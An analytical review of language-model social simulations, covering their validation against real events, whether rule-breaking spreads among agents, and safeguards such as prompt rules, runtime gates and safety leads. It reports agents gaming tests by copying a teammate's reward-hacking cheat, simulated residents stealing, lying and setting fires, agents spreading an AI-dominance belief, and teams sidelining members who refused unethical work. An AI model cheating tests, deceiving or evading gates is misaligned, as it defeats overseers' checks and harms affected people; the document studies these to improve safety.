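Unlike those simulated people, AgentSociety's residents met one another, and Piao and colleagues compared several of the simulation's results with real events. The most demanding comparison was with Hurricane Dorian, which hit the south-eastern United States in 2019. They gave 1,000 residents of a simulated Columbia, South Carolina, real-time weather reports and profiles based on census data. The share of residents travelling fell from 70–90 percent to about 30 percent when the hurricane arrived, then recovered. Records of real visits in the city followed a similar curve, with some differences at the storm's peak.

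The residents' trips changed over time much as real people's did, but the researchers rescaled both curves, so the comparison tests the timing and shape of the change and not the number of trips. It also provides little evidence about how residents influence each other, since each could decide to stay at home after reading the weather report.

Other comparisons were looser. In one, residents modelled on Texans received $1,000 a month, and they spent more and scored lower on a depression scale, as people had in a real Texan trial. Piao and colleagues treat this match as validation, but they compare only the directions of the two effects, which most people would have guessed.

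In another experiment, residents discussed gun control, and all those who heard only opposing arguments moved towards the other side. Of these, 89 percent became more moderate and 11 percent changed sides. Real people can react the opposite way. In a 2018 field experiment by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues, Republicans who followed a liberal Twitter bot for a month became more conservative.

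A simulated Facebook experiment with 20,000 agents offers a sharper test because the size of the real effect is known. On the day of the 2010 American elections, researchers showed millions of Facebook users a reminder to vote, and some also saw the faces of friends who had already voted. *Researchers Build a Virtual World to Run Experiments Over and Over* (Kwok, 2025) reports that Sadegh Shirani and Mohsen Bayati of Stanford simulated the experiment with a network of agents. As in 2010, the reminder with friends' faces worked better than the plain one. But it raised the agents' turnout by 3.9 percent, about ten times the 0.4 percent on Facebook, and its effect on agents who only saw their friends' posts was much smaller than the effect on real users.

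Shirani suggests that agents give every message their full attention, while people soon scroll on to something else, and that people have closer ties to their friends than agents do. The set-up may also have weakened the agents' ties, because the researchers assigned profiles to positions in the network at random. An agent therefore had no more in common with its friends than with strangers.

The simulation made one effect too large and the other too small, so no single correction could fix both. A council using it to choose between a poster campaign and word of mouth could easily choose the wrong one.

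### Where simulated people go wrong

Most simulations have faced weaker tests than this. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 studies in which language-model agents interact to imitate human behaviour. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective judgements, such as whether raters or another language model found the output plausible. About half made some objective comparison, but often of behaviour that didn't bear on the study's question. For example, a study of how a platform's algorithm affects its users needs to show that agents share posts as people do, and natural-sounding posts don't show that.

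Most of the studies also reported a single run. Larooij and Törnberg attribute this partly to cost. They estimate that a small simulation costs $5 per run on a cheap 2025 model and $100 on the more capable GPT-4.1. Testing every combination of ten values for two settings, with ten repetitions of each, takes 1,000 runs. At those prices, the total is $5,000 or $100,000, although the review gives the second figure as half a million.

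Simulated people often vary too little. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites a review in which most studies that measured variety found less of it than in human populations. In the interview study, the standard deviation of survey answers was 0.70 times the real one for agents built from demographics alone, and 0.87 times for agents built from interviews and surveys. If the answers followed a bell curve, people more than two real standard deviations from the average would be about a tenth as common as they should be in the first case and half as common in the second. Granovetter's riot would need such people to start it. *Simulating Public Administration Crisis* (2023) warns that agents' behaviour could also become more uniform over time.

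Simulated people also agree too much with their own political side and with each other. In the interview study, the average correlation between an attitude and a person's ideology was 0.26 among the real participants and 0.57 among agents given only demographic information. Giving agents interviews and surveys lowered it to 0.38. Larooij and Törnberg describe a simulation of Reddit in which early likes and dislikes swayed agents more than they sway people.

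AgentSociety's residents were easily persuaded too. Six research teams each ran a campaign for low-carbon travel in a simulated Beijing, and all six cut emissions by the next day. Real campaigns succeed less often. Not every model produces such agreeable residents, as the fighting in Emergence World's Grok town shows. The amount of conflict in a town may therefore depend more on which model the designers chose than on the community they meant to represent.

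Agents can also appear to discover a result that was in the model's training data. The 2010 Facebook experiment is famous, and Hurricane Dorian was in the news for weeks. One of the five experiments in the interview study came from a 2017 paper whose title includes the claim that dehumanization increases instrumental violence. Among the 1,052 participants, the effect was 0.04 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. The simulations based on demographics nevertheless showed a clear effect of 0.23, in the direction given in the title. Recall can't be the whole explanation, because the simulations based on surveys showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. Still, the PIMMUR audit found that models can often identify what a study is testing, so they may simply supply the expected answer.

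Small changes in the prompt or the model can also affect results. The interview study is partly reassuring, since several versions of its prompt were equally accurate in a check on 64 participants. But when both models were given only demographics, GPT-4o showed little of the loss of variety that the newer Claude Opus 5.5 did, so a newer model isn't necessarily a better stand-in for a population. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls for robustness audits before scientific claims are drawn from these simulations. Towns need such audits more than surveys do, because a slight bias in the prompt's wording can affect every decision and then enter the residents' memories.

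Li and Tao argue that even much better agents wouldn't be enough to reproduce how a community behaves. Its behavior also depends on its voting rules, prices and policing, and on what its members see. In a simulation, the order in which agents act can matter too. If a real policy works by changing what people see, a simulation without a news feed can represent it only by telling the agents about it, which tests how they respond to being told about the policy rather than to the change in what they see.

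Towns have an advantage over bare conversations in reproducing real behavior because they have places, money and laws, but these have to resemble the real community's. Emergence World's 70 percent voting rule helped to shape its politics, and its instant, one-step punches helped to shape its crime, but the designers invented both.

### What the builders reply

Builders mostly defend simulations as a cheap way to prepare real experiments. *Exploring Large Language Model Agents for Piloting Social Experiments* (2025) points out that trials of a universal basic income have cost billions of dollars and taken decades. Bayati suggests running thousands of virtual experiments and testing only the most promising ideas in the real world. The interview study offers some support for this, because simulated and real effects correlated at 0.92 across its five experiments. A simulation may therefore show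 which of two effects is stronger, though five experiments are very few.

Simulations can't yet reliably predict the size of experimental effects. Even with interviews and surveys, the simulated effects were typically 4.9 times too large. The number of participants an experiment needs is proportional to 1/d², where d is the size of the effect, so a researcher who used these simulations to plan a study would recruit only about 1/24 of the people needed.

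Another reply is that better data will fix many of the faults. Combining interviews with surveys roughly halved seven of the eight distortions that Park and colleagues measured. Training a smaller model on other participants' answers closed a median of 69 percent of the gap. Neither approach made choices in the games more human, and the trained model erred in the opposite direction by contributing too much.

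Builders can fairly say that older simulations were no better tested, and Larooij and Törnberg agree that agent-based models had this problem long before language models. But Schelling's model is simple enough to be useful without data, while a town of language models is too complicated for that and usually lacks the data. Larooij and Törnberg suggest using such simulations to explore ideas at an early stage, and they have built one themselves. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) also argues for limiting the claims people make from simulations.

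Both sides accept simulations as a source of ideas, so they are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. They disagree about how much a simulated result is worth before anyone has checked it against real people. The Facebook comparison suggests that an unchecked result is worth very little as evidence of the size of an effect or of how people influence each other.

### When there is nobody to compare with

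Liu and colleagues simulated a dinner party in Roman Pompeii, so they could not retest the real people after two weeks and had to rely on weaker evidence. The 37 people who rated clips could judge whether the behaviour made sense to them, but they had no experience of real Roman dinners to compare it with. The team ran the evening five times to guard against a fluke. Six archaeology experts found the movements historically plausible but pointed out areas that needed stronger historical grounding.

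The experts' approval is limited evidence, because archaeologists had also advised on the rooms, roles, order of events and what each role should do, so the simulation ought to look plausible to archaeologists. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that different assumptions can produce the same overall pattern, so a coherent evening doesn't prove that a real household worked this way.

The simulation supports the claim that if a household had these roles, obligations and rooms, its servants would have spent much of the evening waiting for other people. This claim is useful because it makes a general idea about status specific enough for archaeologists to dispute room by room. The simulation would provide evidence about Pompeii if it predicted traces that nobody had used to build it. For example, if the servants gathered in the same passage in every run, archaeologists could look there for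 benches, worn floors or graffiti, and check whether these are missing from passages that stayed empty in the simulation.

### A test for a town

The hurricane, the Texan trial and the Facebook experiment were all over before anyone simulated them. A town presented as a model of a real community should be tested on events that haven't happened yet, so that the outcomes can't have influenced the model's training or the town's design. Larooij and Törnberg say that, at a minimum, a comparison should fit the model's purpose, use human data and cover several runs. Pattern-oriented modelling, an older approach, also requires a model to match several different patterns at once, which is hard to do by luck.

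A temporary village like the one in Healdsburg would suit such a test, because it has a few hundred people, a fixed opening date and organisers who already run surveys. Before it opened, researchers could interview everyone who agreed to take part, build a simulated resident for each of them, run the simulation many times and publish a range for each prediction.

| What the town predicts | Real data to collect | Floor it has to beat |
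|---|---|---|
| How much each person gives to a common fund | Actual contributions | The average contribution for everyone |
| How many people never attend events, and how many attend nearly all | Attendance records | Last year's figures |
| Which people get to know each other | Surveys at the start and end | Matching people by shared interests and nearby lodgings |
| How many people have heard a piece of news after two, seven and fourteen days | Short polls, after telling ten people | A formula in which everyone passes on news at the same rate |
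| The effect of a small fee for missed dinners | Attendance by a randomly chosen half who face the fee and a half who don't | The organisers' own estimate |

The formula for the share of the gap closed would work for each row. Researchers can't rerun a month in a real village, so the ceiling would have to come from how closely data from the same village in another year, or from a similar village, predicts the real figures. The simulated town should beat the floor on every row and predict the size of each change as well as its direction. If it gives 80 percent ranges, the real figures should fall inside them about 80 percent of the time. Checking this takes dozens of predictions, so the researchers would need to follow many events and pieces of news, preferably in more than one village.

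Researchers should also run the same residents without letting them meet or talk. If the isolated residents predict the village just as well, the simulation has modelled a collection of individuals rather than a community. Rewording the prompts or using a different language model should not change the predictions much.

A town could pass on some rows and fail on others. If it predicted friendships and the spread of news but not the effect of the fee, the organisers could reasonably use it to plan introductions but not to set fees.

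## Does rule-breaking spread from one resident to another?

The Claude-run residents of Emergence World broke no rules in their own town. In the mixed town, two Claude-run residents lived among eight running on other models, and one of the two threatened a neighbour and robbed her twice. Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift, meaning that how well an agent follows the rules depends partly on how the agents around it behave. They write in a post on the company's website that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers.

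If rule-breaking spreads between residents, testing one model at a time misses an important influence on behaviour. A company might approve an agent that behaved well alone, then find that it behaves differently alongside other vendors' agents. But neighbours can affect a resident in more than one way. A resident might copy a theft because thieves seem to get away with it, or it might steal only from someone who has already harmed it. Copying could spread one bad example through a whole population, while each act of revenge requires a new injury.

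### The mixed town's record

Akkil and colleagues compare each model's residents in the mixed town with the residents of the town that ran on that model alone. The rates below are shares of all actions.

| Model | Residents in the mixed town | Violations there | Rate there | Rate in the model's own town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Flora, Mira, Anchor | 219 | 4.2% | 5.3% |
| Grok | Blackbox, Anvil, Genome | 10 | 0.4% | 4.6% |
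| GPT-5-mini | Horizon, Spark | 5 | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Claude | Kade, Lovely | 3 | 0.04% | 0% |

Flora and Mira committed 216 of the 237 violations. The other eight residents committed 21 in total, fewer than expected if rule-breaking spread easily. Lovely, who ran on Claude, lived through the same fires as Kade and broke no rules in about 4,000 actions.

The largest change in the table is among Grok-run residents, who broke the rules about a tenth as often in the mixed town as in their own. Akkil and colleagues suggest that a "low-violation majority" restrained them, but elsewhere in the paper they describe the Claude pair in the same town as living among a "high-violation majority". The first description is closer to the truth by head count. Still, if either majority can be used to explain the residents' behavior, the explanation would fit almost any result.

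Differences in role could also explain much of the drop. The Grok town's 4.6 percent is an average over ten roles, while the 0.4 percent covers only three. Flora and Anchor, both in the Grok town's first-day fights, ran on Gemini in the mixed town. It would be fairer to compare the rates of Blackbox, Anvil and Genome in both towns. Akkil and colleagues have released logs that should make this possible, but they report an individual rate in the Grok town only for Kade.

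Even a real effect of company need not involve norms. Fights feed on themselves, because a punch invites a punch back. Suppose residents start trouble in a share *a* of their actions, and each attack provokes *r* further attacks on average. The total is then

a + ar + ar² + … = a / (1 − r).

If *a* is 0.4 percent and nobody hits back, the total stays at 0.4 percent. If *r* is 0.9, it reaches 4 percent. These values are invented, but they show that violations could have differed tenfold between the two towns even if Grok-run residents were equally ready to start a fight in both, only because their neighbours in the mixed town were less likely to join in.

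The changes for the other models are too small to interpret. Gemini's rate fell by about one percentage point, far less than the gap between its calmest and most violent residents in the mixed town. GPT-5-mini's figures are based on two crimes in one town and five in the other.

### Kade and Flora

Kade committed all three Claude violations. Flora burned three buildings on day 4, and by day 10 she had set fire to Kade's home and the library twice each. Kade confronted her, listed the fires and told her "I'm still here", which the software recorded as intimidation. Kade then stole credits from her twice.

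This looks more like revenge than a new attitude to crime. Kade burned nothing and attacked nobody except Flora. When Flora burned twelve buildings two days later, Kade did not break another rule. A resident who had learned from Flora that stealing was acceptable would probably have robbed someone else too. Akkil and colleagues also call the violations retaliatory, but count them as drift because their definition covers any influence from neighbours. Kade had no arsonist to retaliate against in the Claude town, so we can't tell from the clean record there how Kade would have responded to one.

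The numbers are also very small. Akkil and colleagues do not calculate whether chance could explain the difference, but a rough estimate is easy. At the mixed-town rate of three violations in 4,122 actions, the expected number in Kade's 1,826 actions in the Claude town is

1,826 × 3 / 4,122 ≈ 1.3.

If violations happen independently and Kade behaves the same way in both towns, the chance that Kade has no violations in the Claude town is e^(−1.3), or about 26%.

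The violations were all part of one quarrel, so they were not independent. Treating them as a single outburst lowers the expected number to 0.44, and a clean record would then occur nearly two times in three. The case for a difference is stronger if it includes every Claude-run resident. If the other nine residents of the Claude town were as active as Kade, the town would have had about 18,000 actions. At Kade and Lovely's rate of one outburst in 8,168 actions, about 2.2 outbursts would be expected there, and the chance of none would be about one in nine. That is suggestive, but a single quarrel can't support a general claim about how Claude behaves among rule-breakers.

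The same comparison gives the opposite result for lying. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 lies in the Claude town, but none by Kade or Lovely in the mixed town. The pair's four flags were all for honest offers to pay for votes. The lies probably came from a handful of episodes, which is too few to compare. That explanation is more likely than the one normative drift would suggest, which is that living among residents who stole and set fires made Claude more truthful.

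### Copying a teammate's cheat

To isolate copying from other causes of rule-breaking, a researcher has to control what each agent sees and give it no grievance. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, did this with agents that write code. Each agent received a programming problem and visible tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade code aimed at particular test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if its code returned the wrong answer the faulty test expected. This is a kind of reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

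Most of the 17 experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Seven percent of its agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file showing the code teammates had submitted in the previous round. The software labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Ninety-four percent of agents who saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

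A line in the instructions can also lead agents to cheat, even without a teammate's example. When Vaid told lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Among agents in teams who had an empty file and were not told this, 4 of 68 cheated. The effect of that one line is a reason to be careful with Emergence World's prompts.

Vaid next showed agents the same cheat with different labels. Copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated. The label seems to work as permission, but the code also showed agents how to pass, since no honest solution could.

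Vaid tested how far one cheat could spread in 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw six neighbours' unlabelled code from the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On one problem, where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the remaining agents who cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest. On a second problem, no agent copied the planted cheat in 3,055 submissions, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

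The study's total of 20,111 agents counts each agent once per round. The networks account for 9,167 of that total, from 2,292 agents working for four rounds. The study still had thousands of separate agents, far more than the ten in the mixed town.

Susceptibility also varied by model. Adding one accepted cheat to the file raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent for gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This fits Claude's record in Emergence World, but Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5.

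Vaid's experiments, unlike the mixed town, show that the shared file caused the difference in the agents' behavior. The model, the rule and the problem stayed the same while the file changed. Revenge cannot explain the difference, because nobody had robbed these agents or burned their homes.

### Residents with characters and a past

Coding agents had to discover how to cheat, but the list of tools given to residents of Emergence World describes stealing. The part of Vaid's effect that comes from learning a method should therefore be weaker in a town, though the part that comes from permission could be just as strong. Flora kept burning buildings for more than a week, and a neighbour could reasonably have concluded that the town tolerated it.

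The effect of a resident's memory is harder to predict. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty file. When agents continued in the same conversation, 70 percent of those who had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those who had not. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. A bad example might likewise have much less influence once Emergence World's software has summarised it. A grudge might last longer, because every prompt lists the resident's relationships and the tensions in them.

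The closest test in a town is *PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026), which adapted Smallville's software to study traffic rules. Two residents were running 15 minutes late for a meeting. Just before each reached a red light, scripted characters crossed against it. Residents with the ordinary Smallville design chose to follow them in 46 to 58 percent of their decisions, depending on the model. On GPT-4o, the presence of a police officer who took no action lowered the figure from 58 to 42 percent.

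Copying is a natural explanation, because these residents had names, personalities and memories, and the jaywalkers had done them no harm. Yehia and colleagues also report that eight residents elsewhere on the map never jaywalked, but those eight were not late and did not face the same crossing. Testing a late resident at an empty red light would show whether haste explains some of the jaywalking, but the study lacks that comparison. The models were also old, and each condition had only five runs.

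Associates can also behave alike because the way they met brought similar agents together. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a real case in which agents shared exploits on a message board. Agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it may have attracted agents inclined to cheat as well as leading others to do so. Similarly, Mira and Flora, the couple behind nearly all the mixed town's fires, may both have been inclined to arson before they paired up, or one may have led the other into it.

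### When neighbours improve behaviour

Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating in Vaid's teams and networks. In one experiment without labels, 54 of 84 agents copied a cheat, but 18 did so when a teammate posted a message naming the faulty test and the rule. In the networks, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12 percent with warnings and 30 percent without them. Timing also mattered, since 20 percent of warned agents copied an unlabelled cheat but 82 percent copied one that the system had already accepted.

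The consequences of breaking a rule matter too. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. The prompt mentioned an environmental regulation on large purchases. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. In the condition with a small fine, the fine was $2,400, exactly the amount saved by breaking the rule, but the company was unlikely to get caught, so breaking the rule saved money on average.

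Two of the models, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash, also powered residents of the mixed town. With the small fine, Grok chose a certified supplier 8 percent of the time and Gemini 12 percent. Those rates rose to 92 percent for Grok and 80 percent for Gemini after they read that another company had been fined. News that a peer had escaped an audit lowered Grok's compliance by 28 percentage points.

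Okamoto and colleagues ran each combination only 25 times, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a rise of 84 points is far too large to be noise. This result makes it more plausible that the Grok-run residents really were affected by the residents around them. It also suggests a different cause from the one Akkil and colleagues propose. Grok may have been responding to what happened to offenders rather than to how many of its neighbours behaved well.

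### Spreading false beliefs

A resident can also break a rule because it has the facts wrong. If neighbours convince it that the town has legalised seizing idle credits, it will steal while trying to obey the law. This is plausible, since Flora announced in the mixed town that Article 15 was active when the town hall had rejected it.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested how beliefs pass between agents. They gave one agent in a team of six a belief and an urge to spread it, then checked whether the others endorsed it in their own memory files. Harmless beliefs, such as a devotion to whales, generally spread more easily than hostile ones, such as the view that AI should dominate people. Gemini 3 Flash adopted the belief in AI dominance in some runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted it. Both models also ran residents in the mixed town, where those run by Gemini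 told most of the confirmed lies.

In a second set-up, agents met in pairs and afterwards kept only what they had written in their files. If *p* is the chance that one meeting passes a belief on, the belief tends to spread when each believer meets more than 1/*p* others, or more than five if the chance is one in five. In a town of ten, residents who talk every day easily meet that many others, but they also run out of new people to convince.

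The beliefs often changed as they spread. One began as a claim about American dominance and ended, several agents later, as a remark about the type of computer the agents ran on, but it still spread well. A researcher who counts only how many residents repeat something, as Altera did with its parody religion, could miss that they no longer believe the same thing. Papadopoulos and colleagues had refined their messages over many rounds to make them spread, so an ordinary rumour would probably spread less well.

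False beliefs can take hold without anyone deliberately promoting them. The mixed town's survivors prepared to welcome Lux, who never appeared. The town hall's false record of Lux's creation seems to have worked like the accepted label in Vaid's experiments. Each welcome letter and protocol then gave residents another document that presented Lux as real, much as the AI Village agents' notes sustained their belief in an imaginary contact list.

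Letting residents see images would not necessarily help them check information. In *Multimodal Safety Evaluation in Generative Agent Social Simulations*, Vera, Sanchez and colleagues (2025) built Smallville-style residents that could process both images and text. The residents accepted 45 percent of unsafe actions that were paired with misleading images.

### Separating imitation, retaliation and role

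Placing one Grok resident among nine Claude residents would show whether neighbours affect a resident's behaviour, but not why. To find out why, researchers could run one resident on a language model and script its nine neighbours, as Yehia and colleagues scripted their jaywalkers. The script would determine what the resident sees and suffers during its first few days. The researchers would then count its thefts over the following week and record whom it robs.

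| What the test resident experiences | If residents imitate | If residents retaliate |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps the rules | Few thefts | Few thefts |
| Neighbours rob each other and nothing happens to them | Thefts from anyone | Few thefts |
| Neighbours rob each other and the town fines them | Fewer thefts than without fines | Few thefts |
| One neighbour robs the test resident | Thefts from anyone | Thefts from that neighbour |
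| The test resident loses the same credits in a software fault | Few thefts | Few thefts |

The last condition tests whether need leads to theft. Kade may have robbed Flora partly to replace lost credits, and a resident who steals after losing credits to a software fault has nobody to take revenge on. In a further stage, the script could remove all the offenders. If the test resident kept stealing from peaceful neighbours, its own standards would have changed, which is the strongest sense of normative drift.

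To measure the effect of role, the researchers would give the test resident each of the ten role descriptions in five runs per condition. That makes 50 runs per condition, or 250 for each model. Fifty runs per condition would give about an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between a town where 5 percent of test residents rob a bystander and one where 25 percent do. Comparing individual roles would take many more runs. Since the neighbours are scripts, each run needs a model for only one resident.

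One drawback of using theft as the test offence is that every model was trained on text that condemns it. *NormGym* (2026) avoids this problem by placing a newcomer in a community with an invented rule, which the newcomer has to work out from what others do and whom they punish. A town could add a similar rule, such as a ban on entering the library on odd-numbered days. Few residents would break it out of revenge or need, so if they began to ignore it after seeing their neighbours do so, imitation would be the most likely cause.

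## What can keep residents within the rules?

Flora burned buildings in Emergence World for more than a week, even though the arson tool's description calls arson an extreme criminal act. Designers can try to prevent such behavior by changing what residents read, what the software allows, or who watches them. These safeguards differ in what enforces them and in how well researchers have tested them.

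| Safeguard | What enforces it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in the prompt | The model's own choice | Tests with and without the rule, outside towns |
| Runtime gate | Ordinary code | Tests on airline bookings, none in a town |
| Reviewing one's own plans | The same model, with a second model as judge | Eight simulated evenings |
| Safety lead | One agent with power over the others' work | About 30 runs per set-up, in work teams |
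| Residents' own laws | Other residents, and sometimes software | One published run per town |
| Judging when to make exceptions | The model's own choice, guided by scores | Five runs per condition in a simulated town |

### Rules in the prompt

The ban on arson is one part of a long prompt that also includes Flora's role, her energy level, her quarrels and an exception for characters driven to revenge. All of this affects how likely the model is to choose each tool. The ban makes arson less likely, but the software never checks the model's choice against it, so the building burns if the model calls the arson tool.

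*AgentPolicyForge* (2026) measured how much a written policy helps in situations that encourage an agent to break it. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 made forbidden tool calls in 98.5 percent of these situations when it had not seen the policy and in 14.8 percent when it had.

The remaining risk adds up in a long run. If a resident gives in to each temptation with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that it gives in at least once in *n* temptations is

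1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a resident has a 14.8 percent chance of breaking the rules at each temptation, it has about an 80 percent chance of breaking them at least once in ten temptations. Most of a resident's decisions are far less tempting than these tests, but even a 1 percent risk per decision gives a 63 percent chance of at least one violation in a hundred decisions.

A second language model can check each call before it runs. In the same tests, a model trained for this job cut violations to 8.2 percent, while two general-purpose models cut them to 10.5 and 16.6 percent. These checks also depend on a model's judgement, so they sometimes fail.

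### How a gate blocks a call

A runtime gate takes the decision away from the model. According to the tool list that Akkil and colleagues published, the gate on arson checks only that the resident is at the building. Suppose the designers also required the town to have approved the building's demolition:

1. Flora stands outside the library and calls the arson tool.
2. The software looks up her location before running the tool, and the first condition holds.
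3. It searches the town hall's records for an approved proposal to demolish the library, finds none and rejects the call.
4. The library stays open. Flora's model receives a message explaining the rejection and can choose something else.

The software checks every action Flora tries to take, whether or not she is furious or convinced that the town is on her side. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) calls this enforced compliance, because no action can run without passing the check. If an agent can skip the check, compliance is voluntary and not guaranteed.

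Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested gates directly on simulated airline bookings. They define a gate as a function

g(tool, arguments, records) → allow or reject.

The agent had the airline's policy in writing, but the booking software would carry out forbidden changes anyway. In 78 percent of the failures, the records ended up wrong without any error message. The researchers kept the written policy and added four gates, including one that blocked cancellations the policy didn't allow. With the gates, GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 model, completed 42.0 percent of tasks correctly, up from 29.6 percent, and a larger set of new runs gave nearly the same improvement. The newer GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2 to 71.6 percent, though the researchers didn't repeat that test.

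GPT-4o mini still failed most tasks with the gates in place, because blocking a wrong action doesn't make an agent choose the right one. Gates can also block actions they should allow. The best of the four gates was right all 161 times it blocked a call, but another was right only 5 percent of the time. In Emergence World, a gate that wrongly stopped residents from recharging could kill them.

### Emergence AI's case for verified limits

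Akkil and colleagues conclude in their post on the company's website that no purely neural approach can reliably contain long-running agents, and that "formally verified safety architectures" must become a foundation of autonomous AI. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property for every possible input. For the demolition rule, a proof would have to show that no sequence of tool calls can start a fire without an approved proposal.

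Such a guarantee could have prevented all of the roughly 1,200 crimes in the published runs of Emergence World, because every crime used one of three tools that the software could have strictly gated. But those gates would have stopped none of the confirmed lies, because residents lie with the same speech tool they use for greetings. The software could expose the most common lie, a false plea of poverty, by showing the speaker's balance next to every request for credits, but it has no record that could settle whether an apology is sincere.

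*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Code can enforce a precisely defined rule, and leaving such a rule to the prompt makes it a "Pretty Please" request. Methods for enforcing vague rules, such as a ban on flattery, work only some of the time.

A gate is also only as reliable as the records it reads. The demolition gate would rely on the records of the town hall, whose administrator is a language model. This administrator marked the creation of Lux as implemented although Lux never appeared, and a similar mistake could create a permit that nobody had voted for. *NOMOS* (2026), which converts written policies into gates, reduces this risk by relying on tool results and what the user says, never on the agent's own claims. In a town, the gate would have to ignore neighbours' claims as well. Reddy and colleagues' gates let a call through if the gate crashes,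 which avoids blocking legitimate work but could also let through a call that breaks the rules.

The Emergence World study doesn't test the company's conclusion, because all five towns had the same gates, which Akkil and colleagues describe as a weak form of the idea. The Gemini and Grok towns show that prompt rules can fail badly. The Claude town had the same rules and no crimes, so the prompt was enough to prevent crime for one model in one published run.

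Akkil and colleagues also cite a proof that if a model has any chance of producing some behaviour, an adversary can draw it out with a suitable prompt of limited length. This is a good reason not to treat training as a guarantee, but it doesn't establish how often residents break rules when nobody is attacking them.

Emergence AI has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since its *Building verified autonomy for mission-critical enterprise systems* advertises "formally verified, risk-managed agent networks" to businesses. The airline tests, which are independent of the company, still support part of the argument. They show that gates can help where a written policy has failed, but not that gates need formal proofs. Careful testing may be enough for a simple check of a resident's location. Proofs become more valuable when many gates interact, or when residents can write new tools, as they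 can in Emergence World.

Stronger gates would also change what the crime count measures. The researchers count only successful crimes, so a fully gated town would record none, whatever its residents tried to do. The researchers would need to count blocked attempts too, and check whether residents who can't steal turn to threats or lies instead.

### Reviewing one's own plans

Residents might also catch their own mistakes. Vera and colleagues tested this with residents who can see images as well as read text. They wrote 1,000 scenarios for parties and other social evenings, each with an hourly plan full of dangerous activities and a photograph for each activity. Five residents act out an evening from 7 p.m. to 5 a.m. Every 50 simulated minutes, they review their plans and propose safer replacements, and a separate model judges whether each replacement is safe.

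Residents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced 75 percent of their unsafe plans, compared with 58 percent for the small open model Qwen-VL-2B and 55 percent for GPT-4o mini. These rates come from only eight of the 1,000 scenarios and varied widely. Claude replaced 98 percent of unsafe plans involving fire and heat hazards, while GPT-4o mini replaced 20 percent when an evening combined several risks. The models date from around 2024, and newer ones would probably do better.

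A warning that residents can override is no stronger than a rule in the prompt. One group planned to race across rooftops and kept the plan for more than six simulated hours because it suited the party's mood. The judge had already flagged other rooftop activities as unsafe, but the residents overrode those warnings in their planning until the judge rejected the jumps.

Images can mislead the review too. The 45 percent acceptance rate for unsafe actions with misleading images is hard to interpret, because Vera and colleagues give it only in the paper's summary. In one of the paper's clearer examples, GPT-4o mini changed an activity because the photograph showed a castle instead of a beach. The change had nothing to do with danger, so a high number of revisions doesn't necessarily mean residents are being careful.

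### Putting one agent in charge of safety

A group can behave less safely than its members would alone. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, found this in simulated consultancies and software teams. Some agents refused to work on an unethical proposal, but their colleagues stopped emailing them and finished it.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause. In one task, agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient, which was impossible. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27. Treating 27 patients at $4,000 each and discharging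 the other 73 at $500 each already averages $1,445 per patient.

The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The team's software usually missed more cases than the single agent's. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's software caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower. But Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, 3 points, when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, so the gap doesn't simply grow with ability.

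Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer finished its own part, and often nobody tested the whole system, noticed that it missed patients, or fixed the problem. To measure this, they calculated how much each change to the team improved the results, then how much of that improvement remained after accounting for whether anyone had tested the whole system, noticed the problem and tried to fix it.

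| Change from the ordinary team | More sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Improvement that remained |
|---|---|---|
| One agent does everything | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Written safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

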